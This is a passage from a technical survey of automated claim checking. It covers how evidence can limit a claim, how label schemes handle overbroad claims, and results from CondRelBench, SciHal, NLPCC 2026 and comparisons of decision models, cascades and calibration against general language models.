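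Partial support is the label most easily confused with a limit. A writer repairs a partly supported claim, such as the cholesterol claim, by deleting the unsupported part, so splitting the claim into parts helps. Splitting doesn't help with the broad claim, which has no unsupported part to delete and needs an added qualification.

Evidence E limits a claim H if E neither entails nor contradicts H but entails H restricted to some condition C. The condition must come from the evidence and describe something like a group, a dose or a period. Without that requirement, E would limit any claim it neither entails nor contradicts, because C could be the claim itself, and any text entails that tarovine prevents strokes if tarovine prevents strokes.

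### Testing a claim with and without its condition

An entailment classifier has no label for limits, but a developer can look for one by scoring two forms of the claim. The following procedure is only an illustration:

1. Find a condition in the evidence that the claim omits, such as type 2 diabetes.
2. Write a narrow form of the claim that includes it.
3. Score the narrow form and the original, broad form against the same evidence.
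4. Read the two labels together.

| Narrow form | Broad form | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Entailment | The evidence supports the claim as it stands |
| Entailment | Neutral | The evidence limits the claim |
| Entailment | Contradiction | The evidence confines the effect to the narrow group |
| Neutral | Neutral | The evidence for the claim is missing |
| Contradiction | Contradiction | The evidence conflicts with the claim |

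The test depends on the classifier labelling the broad form correctly, which is hard because deleting a condition leaves the remaining words unchanged. A classifier that relies on word overlap will accept both forms and report full support.

Checking whether a condition limits a claim also requires finding that condition in the evidence. Anuyah and colleagues asked language models to extract relations and their conditions from prostate cancer research papers. With lenient matching of the wording, GPT-5.4-mini recovered 54% of the conditions that annotators had marked, but only 25% of the complete relations with their conditions. On Reddit posts, it recovered 41% of the conditions and 7% of the complete relations.

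If everyone in the tarovine trial was under 60 but the report doesn't mention it, no test on the text can reveal that limit. A condition can also be in the document but far from the result. In *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025) studied biographies and found that when a claim in an article's body needed several sentences from its source as evidence, those sentences were 8.7 sentences apart on average. A checker that scores short passages may never get the finding and its condition in the same passage.

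Each condition in a claim can be kept or removed, so every added condition doubles the number of forms to test. The tarovine finding holds for people with type 2 diabetes, for daily use and over 12 weeks. These three conditions give 2³ = 8 forms, and ten would give 1,024. Removing one condition at a time needs far fewer runs but can miss conditions that overlap. If a study measured blood sugar "before breakfast, while fasting", a claim that omits only one of these phrases may still count as supported. The test would then detect no limit, although omitting both phrases makes the claim too broad.

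The procedure also can't determine how narrow a claim should be. Strictly, the trial's evidence covers only its 240 participants, and even "adults with high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes" generalises beyond them. Readers usually accept that generalisation, so a developer needs a convention for which details count as limits.

### How label schemes treat limits

A classifier can learn directly to recognize evidence that limits a claim if its training labels include that relation, but most labeling schemes don't include it. Two recent competitions went beyond the usual three labels, though only one had a label for overly broad claims.

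SciHal 2025 covered answers from an AI research assistant in two tasks, one with three labels and one with eight (Schopf, Vladika and colleagues, 2025, *Natural Language Inference Fine-tuning for Scientific Hallucination Detection*). The natural language processing conference NLPCC ran a 2026 competition on AI-assisted scientific writing, also with two tasks. One compares a claim with the paper it cites (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *HNR-DAC*). The other checks each sentence of a generated paragraph against text, tables and figures (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *ScienceJudge*).

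The last column below gives the label that seems to fit the broad claim about tarovine best.

| Scheme | Labels | Broad claim |
|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC | Supported; refuted; not enough evidence; conflicting evidence or cherry-picking | Not enough evidence |
| CLIMATE-FEVER | Supports; refutes; not enough information; for the claim as a whole, also disputed | Supports or not enough information |
| SciHal 2025, eight labels | Entailment; unrelated and unverifiable; related but unverifiable; misrepresentation; missing information; numeric error; entity error; opposite meaning | No clear match |
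| NLPCC 2026, cited papers | Supported; overstate; topical match; irrelevant | Overstate |
| NLPCC 2026, paragraphs | Supported; unsupported entity; scope overgeneralization; contradiction; unsupported causal mechanism | Scope overgeneralization |
| Argument analysis | Support; attack; undercut | Support, but for a weaker conclusion |

SciHal has two "unverifiable" labels, one for related evidence that lacks the needed finding and one for unrelated evidence. The "neutral" label merges these cases. The cited-paper task has a similar pair of labels, "topical match" and "irrelevant", but none for contradiction, so a claim that reverses a paper's finding has no obvious label.

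AVeriTeC uses the same label for claims on which sources disagree and claims that cherry-pick facts. A checker needs to compare the sources in the first case and restore the omitted facts in the second. Such mixed labels are hard to learn, and mixed evidence was the weakest category for the language-model agent in the evidence-ledger study.

Undercutting has no equivalent in the other schemes. An undercut gives a reason to doubt that the evidence supports a conclusion, whereas an attack gives a reason to think the conclusion is false. For example, a note that the trial's staff had mixed up the two groups' records would undercut the tarovine report without showing that the drug fails. A classifier that compares one piece of evidence with one claim can't recognise an undercut, because that requires the claim, the report and the note.

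### A learned relation model

A claim-relation model replaces the three NLI labels with any list of relations for which there are labelled examples. One common design first encodes the claim and the evidence separately as vectors u and v of equal length. It then combines them and applies a softmax:

q = softmax(W[u; v; u ⊙ v; |u − v|] + b).

The semicolons join the four parts end to end, ⊙ multiplies the vectors number by number, and |u − v| contains the absolute differences. W has one row of learned weights per relation, b has one number per relation, and q contains the probabilities. With the constructed vectors u = (0.9, 0.2) and v = (0.8, −0.5), the product is (0.72, −0.10) and the absolute difference is (0.1, 0.7). The combined vector is

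(0.9, 0.2, 0.8, −0.5, 0.72, −0.10, 0.1, 0.7).

The product and difference are necessary because joining u and v alone would give each relation a score of the form a·u + c·v + b. The evidence would then add the same amount to the "supports" score whatever the claim was, so every document would rank all claims in the same order. The product and difference let the effect of the evidence depend on the claim. But swapping the two texts changes neither, so only the joined copies of u and v can show which text is narrower.

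A joint encoder avoids this restriction by processing both texts together. A developer can adapt one to new relations by giving its last layer one row of weights per relation. Each extra label adds only 769 weights to a base-sized DeBERTa-v3, but obtaining labelled examples takes more effort than changing the layer.

*SAFE-MR* (Ni, 2026) uses the formula above in a system that checks posts combining an image and text. Its relation labels are "support", "refute" and "irrelevant". The system represents conflict as a link between two pieces of evidence about the same claim, not as a label, because one piece of evidence can't conflict with itself.

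SAFE-MR also has separate outputs for whether a post is false and whether the evidence is sufficient to decide. It declines to answer if the evidence seems insufficient or the verdict is too uncertain. Ni compared it with a baseline trained with the same encoder, evidence and data but only the true-or-false output. SAFE-MR's macro-F1 was 91.2%, 75.8% and 85.2% on three datasets, between 2.2 and 4.9 points above the baseline. In a separate test, SAFE-MR and a method that declined the cases with the lowest class probability could each decline 20% of cases. The error rates on the remaining cases were 8.5% for SAFE-MR and 13.8% for the other method. These results favour judging sufficiency separately, but none of SAFE-MR's relations describes evidence that limits a claim.

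Another option is to replace labels with a degree of support. Walden and colleagues scored about 150,000 Wikipedia claims from −1 (refuted) to 1 (fully supported), mostly with GPT-4o-mini. Most scores were close to 0 or 1, so intermediate scores added little. A score of 0.5 would also not show whether to add a condition to the claim or delete part of it.

### CondRelBench: five versions of one claim

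CondRelBench, by Anuyah and colleagues, is the most direct test of limits. It represents a finding as (E₁, R, E₂ | C), meaning that relation R holds between E₁ and E₂ under condition C, and turns each finding into five claims, called probes. The table applies this scheme to the tarovine report.

| Probe | Change | Constructed example | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Contradict the relation | Tarovine raises systolic blood pressure in adults with high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes. | Not supported |
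| P2 | Replace the condition | Tarovine lowers it in adults with high blood pressure and kidney disease. | Not enough evidence |
| P3 | Remove the condition | Tarovine lowers it in adults with high blood pressure. | Not enough evidence |
| P4 | None | Tarovine lowers it in adults with high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes. | Supported |
| P5 | Contradict the condition | Tarovine lowers it in adults with high blood pressure who do not have type 2 diabetes. | Not supported |

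The findings come from three sources: 3,000 synthetic paragraphs, 200 research papers on prostate cancer from PubMed, and 695 Reddit posts. The synthetic paragraphs were generated from templates, and linguists rewrote them to sound more natural. For the other two sources, two reviewers checked every finding and kept only those they both accepted. The benchmark has 37,268 probes from the synthetic paragraphs, 6,961 from PubMed, and 7,883 from Reddit.

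The overgeneralization rate (OGR) is the share of probes with an altered condition that a model accepts:

OGR = (P2, P3 and P5 probes labelled "supported") / (all P2, P3 and P5 probes).

The scope preservation score (SPS) counts a finding only if the model labels all five of its probes correctly:

SPS = (findings with all five probes correct) / (findings with a complete set of five probes).

Both OGR and SPS are necessary because a model that always answers "not supported" has a perfect OGR of 0% but also an SPS of 0%. SPS is strict because a model that gets each type of probe right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would score 0.9⁵ ≈ 59%.

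The table shows results on PubMed. The language models received instructions, sometimes with worked examples, and their rows show results from each model's best prompt. SciBERT and PubMedBERT are versions of BERT pretrained on scientific and biomedical text. Anuyah and colleagues then trained both models on the synthetic probes.

| Model | Macro-F1 | P4 correct (original) | P3 correct (condition removed) | OGR | SPS |
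|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 53.1% | 92.9% | 14.5% | 35.9% | 3.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 63.6% | 91.7% | 46.9% | 30.6% | 15.4% |
| Phi-4-mini | 64.4% | 77.1% | 67.8% | 22.1% | 16.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 65.4% | 92.0% | 52.7% | 29.9% | 19.7% |
| SciBERT | 93.1% | 87.4% | 96.3% | 0.7% | 77.2% |
| PubMedBERT | 93.6% | 90.9% | 98.1% | 0.8% | 76.7% |

Kimi-K2 labelled almost every original claim correctly, but only one in seven once the condition was removed. The small encoders did much better, despite training only on synthetic text. Training PubMedBERT on PubMed probes instead raised its macro-F1 to 97.7% and its SPS to 90.8%. The four language models date from 2024 and 2025, so the comparison doesn't show how the best current models would do.

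Part of the gap may come from the benchmark's labels. The P5 example above is neutral under the NLI definition, because the report contains nothing about people without diabetes. CondRelBench labels it "not supported", the same label it uses for contradictions. That label fits a text which states that an effect occurs only in one group, but many texts don't say this. A language model that follows the NLI definition therefore loses points on P5 and can't score on SPS, while a trained encoder learns the benchmark's convention. This problem doesn't affect the OGR, which counts only wrong "supported" answers, and the encoders were far ahead on that measure too on PubMed.

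The encoders may also have learned patterns in how the probes are worded. All three sources use the same five kinds of change, and contradicting a condition often adds a "not". A claim-only baseline would show how many labels a classifier can guess from wording alone.

### From synthetic text to Reddit

The encoders' advantage depended on the kind of text. The next table shows the macro-F1 of encoders trained on synthetic probes, with the SPS on Reddit in the last column.

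| Encoder | Synthetic test | PubMed | Reddit | SPS on Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 98.9% | 88.3% | 48.5% | 13.6% |
| BioBERT | 99.4% | 88.5% | 53.1% | 18.8% |
| PubMedBERT | 99.2% | 93.6% | 53.6% | 21.4% |
| SciBERT | 99.2% | 93.1% | 59.1% | 25.6% |

On Reddit, Llama-3.3-70B had a macro-F1 of 69.6% without training on the task, higher than all four encoders, but its SPS was only 19.9%. Anuyah and colleagues attribute the encoders' drop to how people express conditions in informal posts, where a condition may be implicit or several sentences away.

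SciBERT rarely overgeneralised on Reddit, where its OGR was 0.6%, lower than on PubMed. It labelled about 99% of the P1 and P5 probes correctly but recognised only 31% of the original claims. Its F1 for "not supported" implies that it gave this answer to about three-quarters of all probes. A developer who tracked only the OGR would conclude that SciBERT handled Reddit very well.

Training on Reddit probes helped, and the small language model Phi-4-mini then reached a macro-F1 of 91.5% and an SPS of 64.9%, ahead of the encoders. Training a model to extract findings as well as judge probes did not help. Phi-4-mini's macro-F1 on PubMed fell from 75.8% to 20.6% because it began to output "not supported" almost every time, while the encoders lost at most four points. Extracting a condition and judging what follows from it seem to be separate skills, although Anuyah and colleagues did not establish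 why Phi-4-mini failed.

A system can also exploit tests built from altered versions of one example if it sees the versions together. SciClaimEval, a competition on scientific tables and figures, gives each claim two versions of its evidence, only one of which supports it. *Overview of the NTCIR-19 SciClaimEval Task* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best systems got both versions right for 98.1% of pairs. All six leading systems compared the versions. The best system that judged each version separately, as a checker has to do in practice, scored 24.3 points lower.

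### SciHal 2025: small encoders on disputed cases

SciHal's organisers took questions that researchers had asked a live assistant, which retrieved scientific abstracts and wrote answers. The organisers extracted individual claims from the answers and used a language model to alter 75% of them, creating errors of each type. Schopf and colleagues compared prompted language models with classifiers they trained on the competition's data. The scores are F1 averaged over the three labels of the simpler task, weighted by how common each label is.

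| System | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, majority of ten answers | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1, splitting the claim first | 44% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 50% |
| DeBERTa-v3, fine-tuned | 57% |
| ModernBERT, fine-tuned | 57% |
| Vote of three fine-tuned encoders | 60% |

A vote among three encoders placed first among nine teams. On the task with eight labels, a single fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3 scored 50% and came second. Unlike the Llama model, both encoder systems had already been trained on large NLI collections.

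However, the test set favoured the encoders. It contains only claims on which a subject expert and a language-model checker first disagreed, and other experts then settled the label. It therefore leaves out the claims they agreed on, which a prompted model is most likely to get right. The ranking applies to disputed claims and probably exaggerates the encoders' lead on ordinary ones.

Schopf and colleagues also found that the labels were inconsistent. When similar claims contained information missing from the source, experts had marked some "contradiction" and others "unverifiable". A trained classifier can learn the annotators' habits, while a prompted model follows the written definitions. Splitting claims made DeepSeek-R1 too strict, because it rejected a whole claim over one unsupported detail that the annotators had accepted.

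The choice of training data mattered almost as much as the choice of model. DeBERTa-v3 scored 50% after training on claims where the expert and the language model agreed, and 57% after training on disputed claims like those in the test.

### NLPCC 2026: overstated claims about cited papers

In the cited-paper task, a system receives a claim and the full paper the claim cites. It must choose one of the four labels and list up to three paragraphs as evidence. The training set has 1,945 claims. The development set has 217, of which 103 are supported and the other three labels have 38 each.

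Wang and colleagues built a system in two stages. A reranker scores every paragraph against the claim, and a classifier based on a language model with 27 billion parameters then labels the claim using the top paragraph. The difficulty for the reranker is that most paragraphs in a paper share the claim's terms. They therefore trained it on hard negatives, which are wrong examples that closely resemble right ones. An untrained reranker scored all paragraphs, and the 15 highest-scoring wrong paragraphs became the negatives for each correct one. With s⁺ as the score of the correct paragraph and sⱼ⁻ as the scores of the wrong ones, training minimises

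loss = −ln[exp(s⁺) / (exp(s⁺) + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ⁻))].

The reranker put a correct paragraph first 30 percentage points more often with these negatives than with 15 random paragraphs from the same paper.

Wang and colleagues' second change was to train the classifier on the paragraph the reranker had ranked first, for all four labels. Irrelevant claims have no correct evidence, so a classifier trained on correct evidence gets an empty passage for each of them and can learn that an empty passage means "irrelevant". That cue disappears in use because the reranker always supplies a paragraph. The table shows F1 for each label on the development set.

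| System | Supported | Overstate | Topical match | Irrelevant | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 61.6% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 51.7% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, prompted | 67.7% | 59.0% | 6.5% | 65.8% | 49.7% |
| Classifier trained on correct evidence | 97.1% | 94.6% | 74.0% | 53.9% | 79.9% |
| The same, with hard negatives | 95.8% | 94.6% | 84.7% | 73.3% | 87.1% |
| Classifier trained on retrieved evidence | 99.0% | 96.0% | 93.3% | 97.4% | 96.4% |
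| The same, with hard negatives | 99.0% | 96.0% | 92.1% | 96.0% | 95.8% |

Hard negatives added seven points when the classifier had trained on correct evidence, but nothing when it had trained on retrieved evidence. With retrieved evidence, they still improved the choice of paragraphs. The share of claims with both a correct label and correct evidence rose from 93.1% to 94.5%, a difference of three claims.

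The scores for "overstate" barely changed when the evidence improved, so they are weaker evidence than they appear that a classifier can learn to recognise when evidence limits a claim. On the hidden test set, macro-F1 was still 93.1%, while the share of claims with both a correct label and correct evidence fell to 70.2%. The classifier often chose the right label even when the system failed to list an annotated paragraph. Some of the paragraphs the system listed may have been adequate evidence that the annotators had not marked. Overstated claims may also have recognisable wording, such as sweeping terms, that lets the classifier spot them with little evidence. Running the classifier on the claims alone would help distinguish these explanations.

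Li, Li and Wan (2026), in *NLPCC 2026 Task 10*, used smaller models for this task, combining a DeBERTa classifier that works with paragraphs and another that works with the whole document. The classifiers predicted "topical match" too often, so the researchers adjusted the decision rule for each label separately. They attribute their gains on the labels to this adjustment and to the differences between the two models.

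### ScienceJudge: training on patterns of error

The paragraph task has many more supported sentences than errors. Cai and colleagues trained on 14,818 supported sentences and only 543 that overgeneralise. To get more errors, they had GPT-5.5 describe what had changed in each labelled error, then grouped the descriptions into patterns, such as widening a result from one dataset to all datasets. A language model then applied these patterns to supported sentences, changing one sentence at a time. Of 100 new examples checked, 94 were clearly valid, and most of the doubtful ones had widened a claim's scope.

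The table shows F1 on 1,702 sentences that Cai and colleagues held out. Qwen3-VL-8B is an 8-billion-parameter model for images and text.

| System | Supported | Entity | Scope | Contradiction | Causal | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, prompted | 81.0% | 28.7% | 0.0% | 11.5% | 9.1% | 26.1% |
| The same, fine-tuned | 98.3% | 72.9% | 80.3% | 57.8% | 84.2% | 78.7% |
| With pattern-based errors | 98.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 66.7% | 82.5% | 81.5% |
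| With errors from other sciences | 98.3% | 79.7% | 83.1% | 43.5% | 80.6% | 77.0% |
| GPT-5.5, general prompt | 75.6% | 31.8% | 23.5% | 34.7% | 16.4% | 36.4% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed prompt | 96.1% | 69.5% | 59.1% | 53.3% | 90.0% | 73.6% |
| ScienceJudge, weighted vote of seven models | 98.7% | 84.3% | 85.0% | 68.8% | 86.6% | 84.7% |

Ordinary fine-tuning accounts for most of the improvement, raising the F1 for overgeneralised sentences from 0% to 80.3%. The F1 was 80.0% with the pattern-based errors and 83.1% with errors from biomedicine, materials science and physics. The held-out set contains only about 60 overgeneralised sentences, so a gain of that size could come from two or three of them.

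The detailed prompt, which told GPT-5.5 how to distinguish labels that models often confuse, doubled the model's macro-F1. Comparing the fine-tuned model only with GPT-5.5 under the general prompt would have greatly exaggerated the value of training. Even with the detailed prompt, GPT-5.5 scored 21 points below the fine-tuned model on scope, though it was the best single model on unsupported causal explanations.

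ScienceJudge won the competition, but its score fell from 86.9% in development to 51.9% in the first official phase, then rose to 86.0% in the second. The score averages macro-F1 and the share of paragraphs in which every sentence has the right label. The next two systems also did far worse in the first phase than in the second, so the first test set was probably harder or differed more from the training data. Cai and colleagues had also used the development set to choose their models and set the voting weights, which inflated the development score.

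## Comparison with general language models: accuracy, errors and cost

Instead of training a claim checker, a developer can ask one of the most capable general language models whether a document supports a claim. A trained checker is still worth using if it matches that model's accuracy at a lower price, or if it answers faster, gives results that are easier to reproduce or provides a more useful probability. Several studies from late 2026 test this with decision models, which return a probability for each listed answer instead of writing text.

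### Equal scores, different errors

Do Rosario and Atef gave the same 495 claims to TypeSafe's decision model Jev and OpenAI's frontier model GPT-6 Astra. The claims came from LLM-AggreFact's development set, 45 from each of its eleven datasets. Both systems received the same definitions of "supported" and "not supported". GPT-6 Astra ran at low reasoning effort and had to answer in one word.

| | Jev | GPT-6 Astra |
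|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, averaged over datasets | 73.27% | 73.83% |
| Supported claims wrongly rejected, of 297 | 54 | 79 |
| Unsupported claims wrongly accepted, of 198 | 46 | 28 |
| False-verification rate | 23.2% | 14.1% |
| Cost per thousand claims | $0.048 | $8.93 |

The 95% interval for the difference in balanced accuracy runs from 5.6 points in GPT-6 Astra's favour to 4.5 points in Jev's, so the sample is too small to show which system is more accurate, or that they are equally accurate. It is large enough to show that their false-verification rates differ, by 9.1 points with an interval of 4.6 to 13.6.

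Balanced accuracy barely reflects this difference because Jev accepts more claims of both kinds than GPT-6 Astra does. Over the whole sample, Jev accepted 9.1 percentage points more of the unsupported claims, which lowers its score, and 8.4 points more of the supported ones, which raises it. Balanced accuracy averages the two effects, so they almost cancel. A user who sees only the accepted claims would notice the difference, since 84.1% of the claims Jev accepted had support, compared with 88.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

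The ranking of the two systems also changes easily. Jev leads on plain accuracy, 79.8% to 78.4%, because 60% of the claims are supported and it accepts more of them. An earlier run of Jev on the same claims gave seven different verdicts and scored 72.44%, so the gap between Jev's two scores was larger than the gap between Jev and GPT-6 Astra. Do Rosario and Atef also found that GPT-6 Astra's prompt, unlike Jev's, didn't mention wrong names. When they added the phrase and reran the model, its score rose from 73.06% to 73.83%, from just behind Jev to just ahead. Small datasets make such swings likely. RAGTruth contributed only four unsupported claims, so changing the verdict on one of them moves the overall average by 1.1 points.

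More reasoning did not help much. At high effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 74.11% and cost $10.70 per thousand claims.

*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger contrast in errors. The task was to detect content in whole responses from RAGTruth that the supplied source contradicts or does not support. GPT-6 Sol is another general model from OpenAI.

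| Model | Balanced accuracy | Unfaithful responses missed | Faithful responses flagged | Cost per thousand responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's Decider | 82.7% | 31.5% | 3.2% | $0.03 |
| Jev | 82.5% | 20.6% | 14.4% | $0.08 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.7% | 5.9% | 28.8% | $4.10 |

Anyone choosing by balanced accuracy would see a three-way tie, although the Decider misses five times as many unfaithful responses as GPT-6 Sol.

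Decision models don't always accept more false claims than general language models do. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared Jev with GPT-6 Astra on 3,000 answers from HaluEval, a dataset of correct and invented answers with evidence. Jev caught 80.1% of the invented answers and GPT-6 Astra caught 79.6%. Jev's overall accuracy was slightly lower, at 87.3% against 88.4%, because it rejected more of the correct answers. A checker's false-verification rate on one kind of text therefore poorly predicts its rate on another.

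Li and colleagues found that Jev was within about two points of GPT-6 Astra when a judge could decide directly from the text, as in checking an answer against evidence. When the judge had to work something out, Jev scored 12.9 points lower on code, 14.3 on mathematics and 27.6 on logic puzzles. Most claim checking is of the first kind, but checking a claim that requires several calculations from a table may be closer to the second. None of these studies tested such claims separately.

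### A baseline that failed to reproduce

Do Rosario and Atef also ran the Flan-T5-large version of MiniCheck on the 495 claims. It scored 61.6%, with an interval of 56.3% to 66.7%, compared with its published score of 75.0% on LLM-AggreFact's test set. Trying 454 thresholds raised the score by only 0.9 points.

They left MiniCheck out of the comparison because they could not tell whether the model or their adaptation of its released code was at fault. The labels and scoring code are unlikely causes, since all the systems shared them. Steps that only MiniCheck needed, such as dividing documents into chunks and combining the chunk scores, are more likely causes.

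If they had kept the result, their paper would have shown a trained checker about 12 points behind both other systems, a difference far too large to be due to chance. A significance test cannot detect a badly installed baseline. When a paper reports that an elaborate checker beats a trained model, readers should look for evidence that the trained model first reproduced its published score on the original data, because otherwise the margin may come from a faulty set-up.

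The exclusion also leaves the study with two commercial models and no working open checker, so the results don't show whether a model with under a billion parameters would also have tied with them.

### Sorting claims and flagging mistakes

Jev returns a probability p that the evidence supports the claim. A developer can use p to rank claims from best to worst supported. The developer can also use the confidence c = max(p, 1 − p), the probability of the answer the model chose, to find verdicts that are probably wrong, so that a person or a stronger model can check them.

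A model can be good at sorting and bad at flagging its mistakes, as six constructed claims show.

| Claim | Correct label | p | Verdict | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Supported | 0.97 | Right | 0.97 |
| B | Supported | 0.96 | Right | 0.96 |
| C | Supported | 0.60 | Right | 0.60 |
| D | Unsupported | 0.90 | Wrong | 0.90 |
| E | Unsupported | 0.20 | Right | 0.80 |
| F | Unsupported | 0.15 | Right | 0.85 |

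In eight of the nine possible pairs of a supported and an unsupported claim, p is higher for the supported claim, which gives an AUC of 0.89. But only two of the five correct verdicts have higher confidence than the wrong one, so the AUC for flagging mistakes is 0.40, worse than chance.

On the 495 claims, Jev's AUC was 0.868 for sorting and 0.722 for flagging its own mistakes. Liu and colleagues found similar AUCs for flagging mistakes, from 0.67 to 0.73, in five decision models, with each model's AUC averaged over five types of error. Quoting only the sorting AUC makes a model look better at flagging answers that need review than it is.

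Neither figure shows whether the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that verdicts with a confidence of 90% are right 90% of the time. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. It divides the predictions into bins by probability and computes

ECE = Σ (share of predictions in bin) × |observed rate in bin − average probability in bin|.

Jev's was 0.099. In its worst bin, Jev gave claims about a 5% chance of being supported, but 29% of them were.

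Developers often try to correct such errors with temperature scaling, which divides a model's logits by a constant fitted on labelled examples. Li and colleagues fitted the constant separately for three tasks. On new examples, average loss fell from 0.496 to 0.304 on HaluEval but rose slightly on the other two. With two labels, scaling leaves the order of the confidences unchanged, so it cannot make low confidence a better indicator of mistakes within a task.

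GPT-6 Astra offers no comparable probability because OpenAI's service does not provide the model's token probabilities. A developer can ask a language model to give a confidence level, but the answer may be of little use. In Liu and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Sol gave a confidence of at least 90% for 88% of its decisions, including 69% of its errors. Four of the five decision models made only 10–30% of their errors with confidence that high.

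The simplest use of confidence is to accept only confident verdicts and withhold the rest. Do Rosario and Atef measured the effect for Jev.

| Claims answered | Accepted claims that are supported | False-verification rate among answered claims |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84.1% | 23.2% |
| 82.8% | 87.4% | 18.7% |
| 55.8% | 91.3% | 10.7% |
| 35.2% | 97.1% | 2.1% |

The last row is attractive for a product that must rarely mark an invented statement as verified, but it leaves almost two-thirds of the claims unanswered.

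### Cascades and the random control

A cascade sends those uncertain claims to a second model. It uses Jev's verdict when c reaches a threshold and GPT-6 Astra's otherwise. The cascade always takes its verdict from one of the two models, whereas the fused system in the SciFact and CliniFact study turned every disagreement into "not enough evidence".

If a cascade escalates a share s of the claims, and those claims are of average length, its cost is

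cost of Jev + s × cost of GPT-6 Astra.

Do Rosario and Atef chose the threshold by cross-fitting. They divided the claims into five parts, found the best threshold on four of them and applied it to the fifth, until every claim had a verdict from a threshold chosen without it. They repeated this with 200 different divisions. As a control, they sent a similar share of claims, chosen at random, to GPT-6 Astra.

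| Set-up | Claims sent to GPT-6 Astra | Balanced accuracy | Cost per thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 0% | 73.27% | $0.048 |
| Random escalation | 30.9% | 73.36% | $2.81 |
| Cascade | 29.9% | 74.10% | $2.92 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 100% | 73.83% | $8.93 |
| Escalating exactly Jev's errors | 20.2% | 82.91% | $1.60 |

The cascade matched GPT-6 Astra at a third of the cost, but so did random escalation, within the study's margin of error. A random mixture of two systems scores, on average, between them, so when the two are nearly tied, any random mixture will tie as well. The saving came from using GPT-6 Astra less often. Escalating by confidence scored 0.65 to 2.51 points higher than escalating at random across all six escalation shares tested, but the sample was too small to establish that the advantage was real.

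The cascade cost 61 times as much as Jev alone and gained 0.83 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It also accepted more unsupported claims than GPT-6 Astra did, with a false-verification rate of 19.2%. Escalating the same share of claims at random would give a rate of about 20.5% on average, so using the confidence signal to choose them reduced false verifications only slightly.

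Do Rosario and Atef also measured how much choosing the threshold on the same claims used for scoring inflates the result. It gave 75.82% accuracy at $1.62, which is more accurate and cheaper than the cross-fitted result. They had published this inflated result in an earlier article. The threshold was also unstable. Of 1,000 fits, 669 produced a threshold that escalates 17.2% of claims and 253 produced one that escalates 64.8%.

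The last row of the table shows that GPT-6 Astra was right on 34 of the 100 claims that Jev got wrong. Both models failed on the other 66, three times as many as would be expected if their errors were independent. Even so, if some signal could identify Jev's mistakes, using GPT-6 Astra for those claims would give a large gain in accuracy.

Shared errors were even more common in a study of rubric grading, in which a judge decides how well a text meets a list of criteria. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave three cheaper language models the items behind 84 of Jev's most confident errors. The models repeated Jev's wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. A cascade accepts such confident verdicts without escalating them, but escalating these errors to the three models would rarely have corrected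 them. Cascades that began with Jev and used those models as the second stage beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even with thresholds chosen on the test data.

Cascades have worked better where the second model is clearly stronger. Li and colleagues fixed their thresholds in advance and tested a cascade on picking the better response in each of 1,610 pairs. It escalated 31% of the pairs and was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 Astra at 41% of the cost. On the harder part of this data, Jev alone trailed GPT-6 Astra by 12 points. The cascade escalated 65% of those pairs and closed 94% of the gap, whereas random escalation would close about 65% of it on average, so Jev's confidence was useful for choosing which pairs to escalate. The task was not claim checking, but the result suggests that cascades in general need a second model that is right where the first one is unsure.

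That second model can be cheap. On the RAGTruth responses, Liu and colleagues sent the Decider's least confident cases to another decision model. Balanced accuracy rose to 84.6%, two points above either the Decider or GPT-6 Sol alone, for a few per cent of GPT-6 Sol's cost. When they used cross-fitting to choose the share of cases to escalate, their cascades' scores fell by at most about half a point. But they chose which models to combine, and in what order, using the full test data.

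### GauntletScore and RAIM

GauntletScore, introduced in the previous discussion of decision models, puts each part of a claim to several models. Hobbs and Hinson, whose company sells the system, call these models readers. The two decision models, Readers A and B, see every claim. Reader C, a frontier model, joins in unless both of them confidently accept it. The system combines the answers as follows:

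1. It starts at even odds that the claim is supported and multiplies the odds by a ratio for each answer. The ratio reflects how much more likely that answer is if the claim is supported than if it is not. A cap limits the effect of any one answer.
2. It counts a contradiction only if two readers agree on it.
3. If the readers disagree, a weighted vote decides.

For example, if two answers had ratios of 4 and 3, the odds of support would be 12 to 1, a probability of 92%.

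GauntletScore reached a balanced accuracy of 79.51% on the full LLM-AggreFact test set, with an interval of 78.47% to 80.53%. The score of the best published single model falls well within that interval. Hobbs and Hinson froze the system before the test and ran it once, so they could not have tuned it on the test claims.

The largest gain was on AggreFact-CNN, where the claims are news summaries of several sentences. GauntletScore scored 76.45% there, more than nine points above Reader A. It gave the right verdict on 15 claims that Reader A got wrong. Eight of those depended on reading the summary one sentence at a time, so claim splitting accounts for much of the gain. FactCG, a trained encoder with under a billion parameters, came next at 70.1%, ahead of the six published models with the highest overall averages, which scored between 63.9% and 67.8% there.

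GauntletScore's strictness was a disadvantage on the Wikipedia claims in WiCE, where it scored 81.94% and Reader A scored 85.84%. It accepted only 71% of the supported claims, compared with Reader A's 88%. In a sample of its errors, it had often rejected a fair paraphrase or a claim with a trivial detail missing.

A rule that compares numbers in the claim and the source did no better than the surface-cue rules described earlier. It rejected 107 supported claims and 29 unsupported ones, so almost four in five of its rejections were wrong. But supported claims are much more common in the test set, and these counts are 0.47% of all supported claims and 0.45% of all unsupported ones, so the rule barely changed balanced accuracy over the pooled claims.

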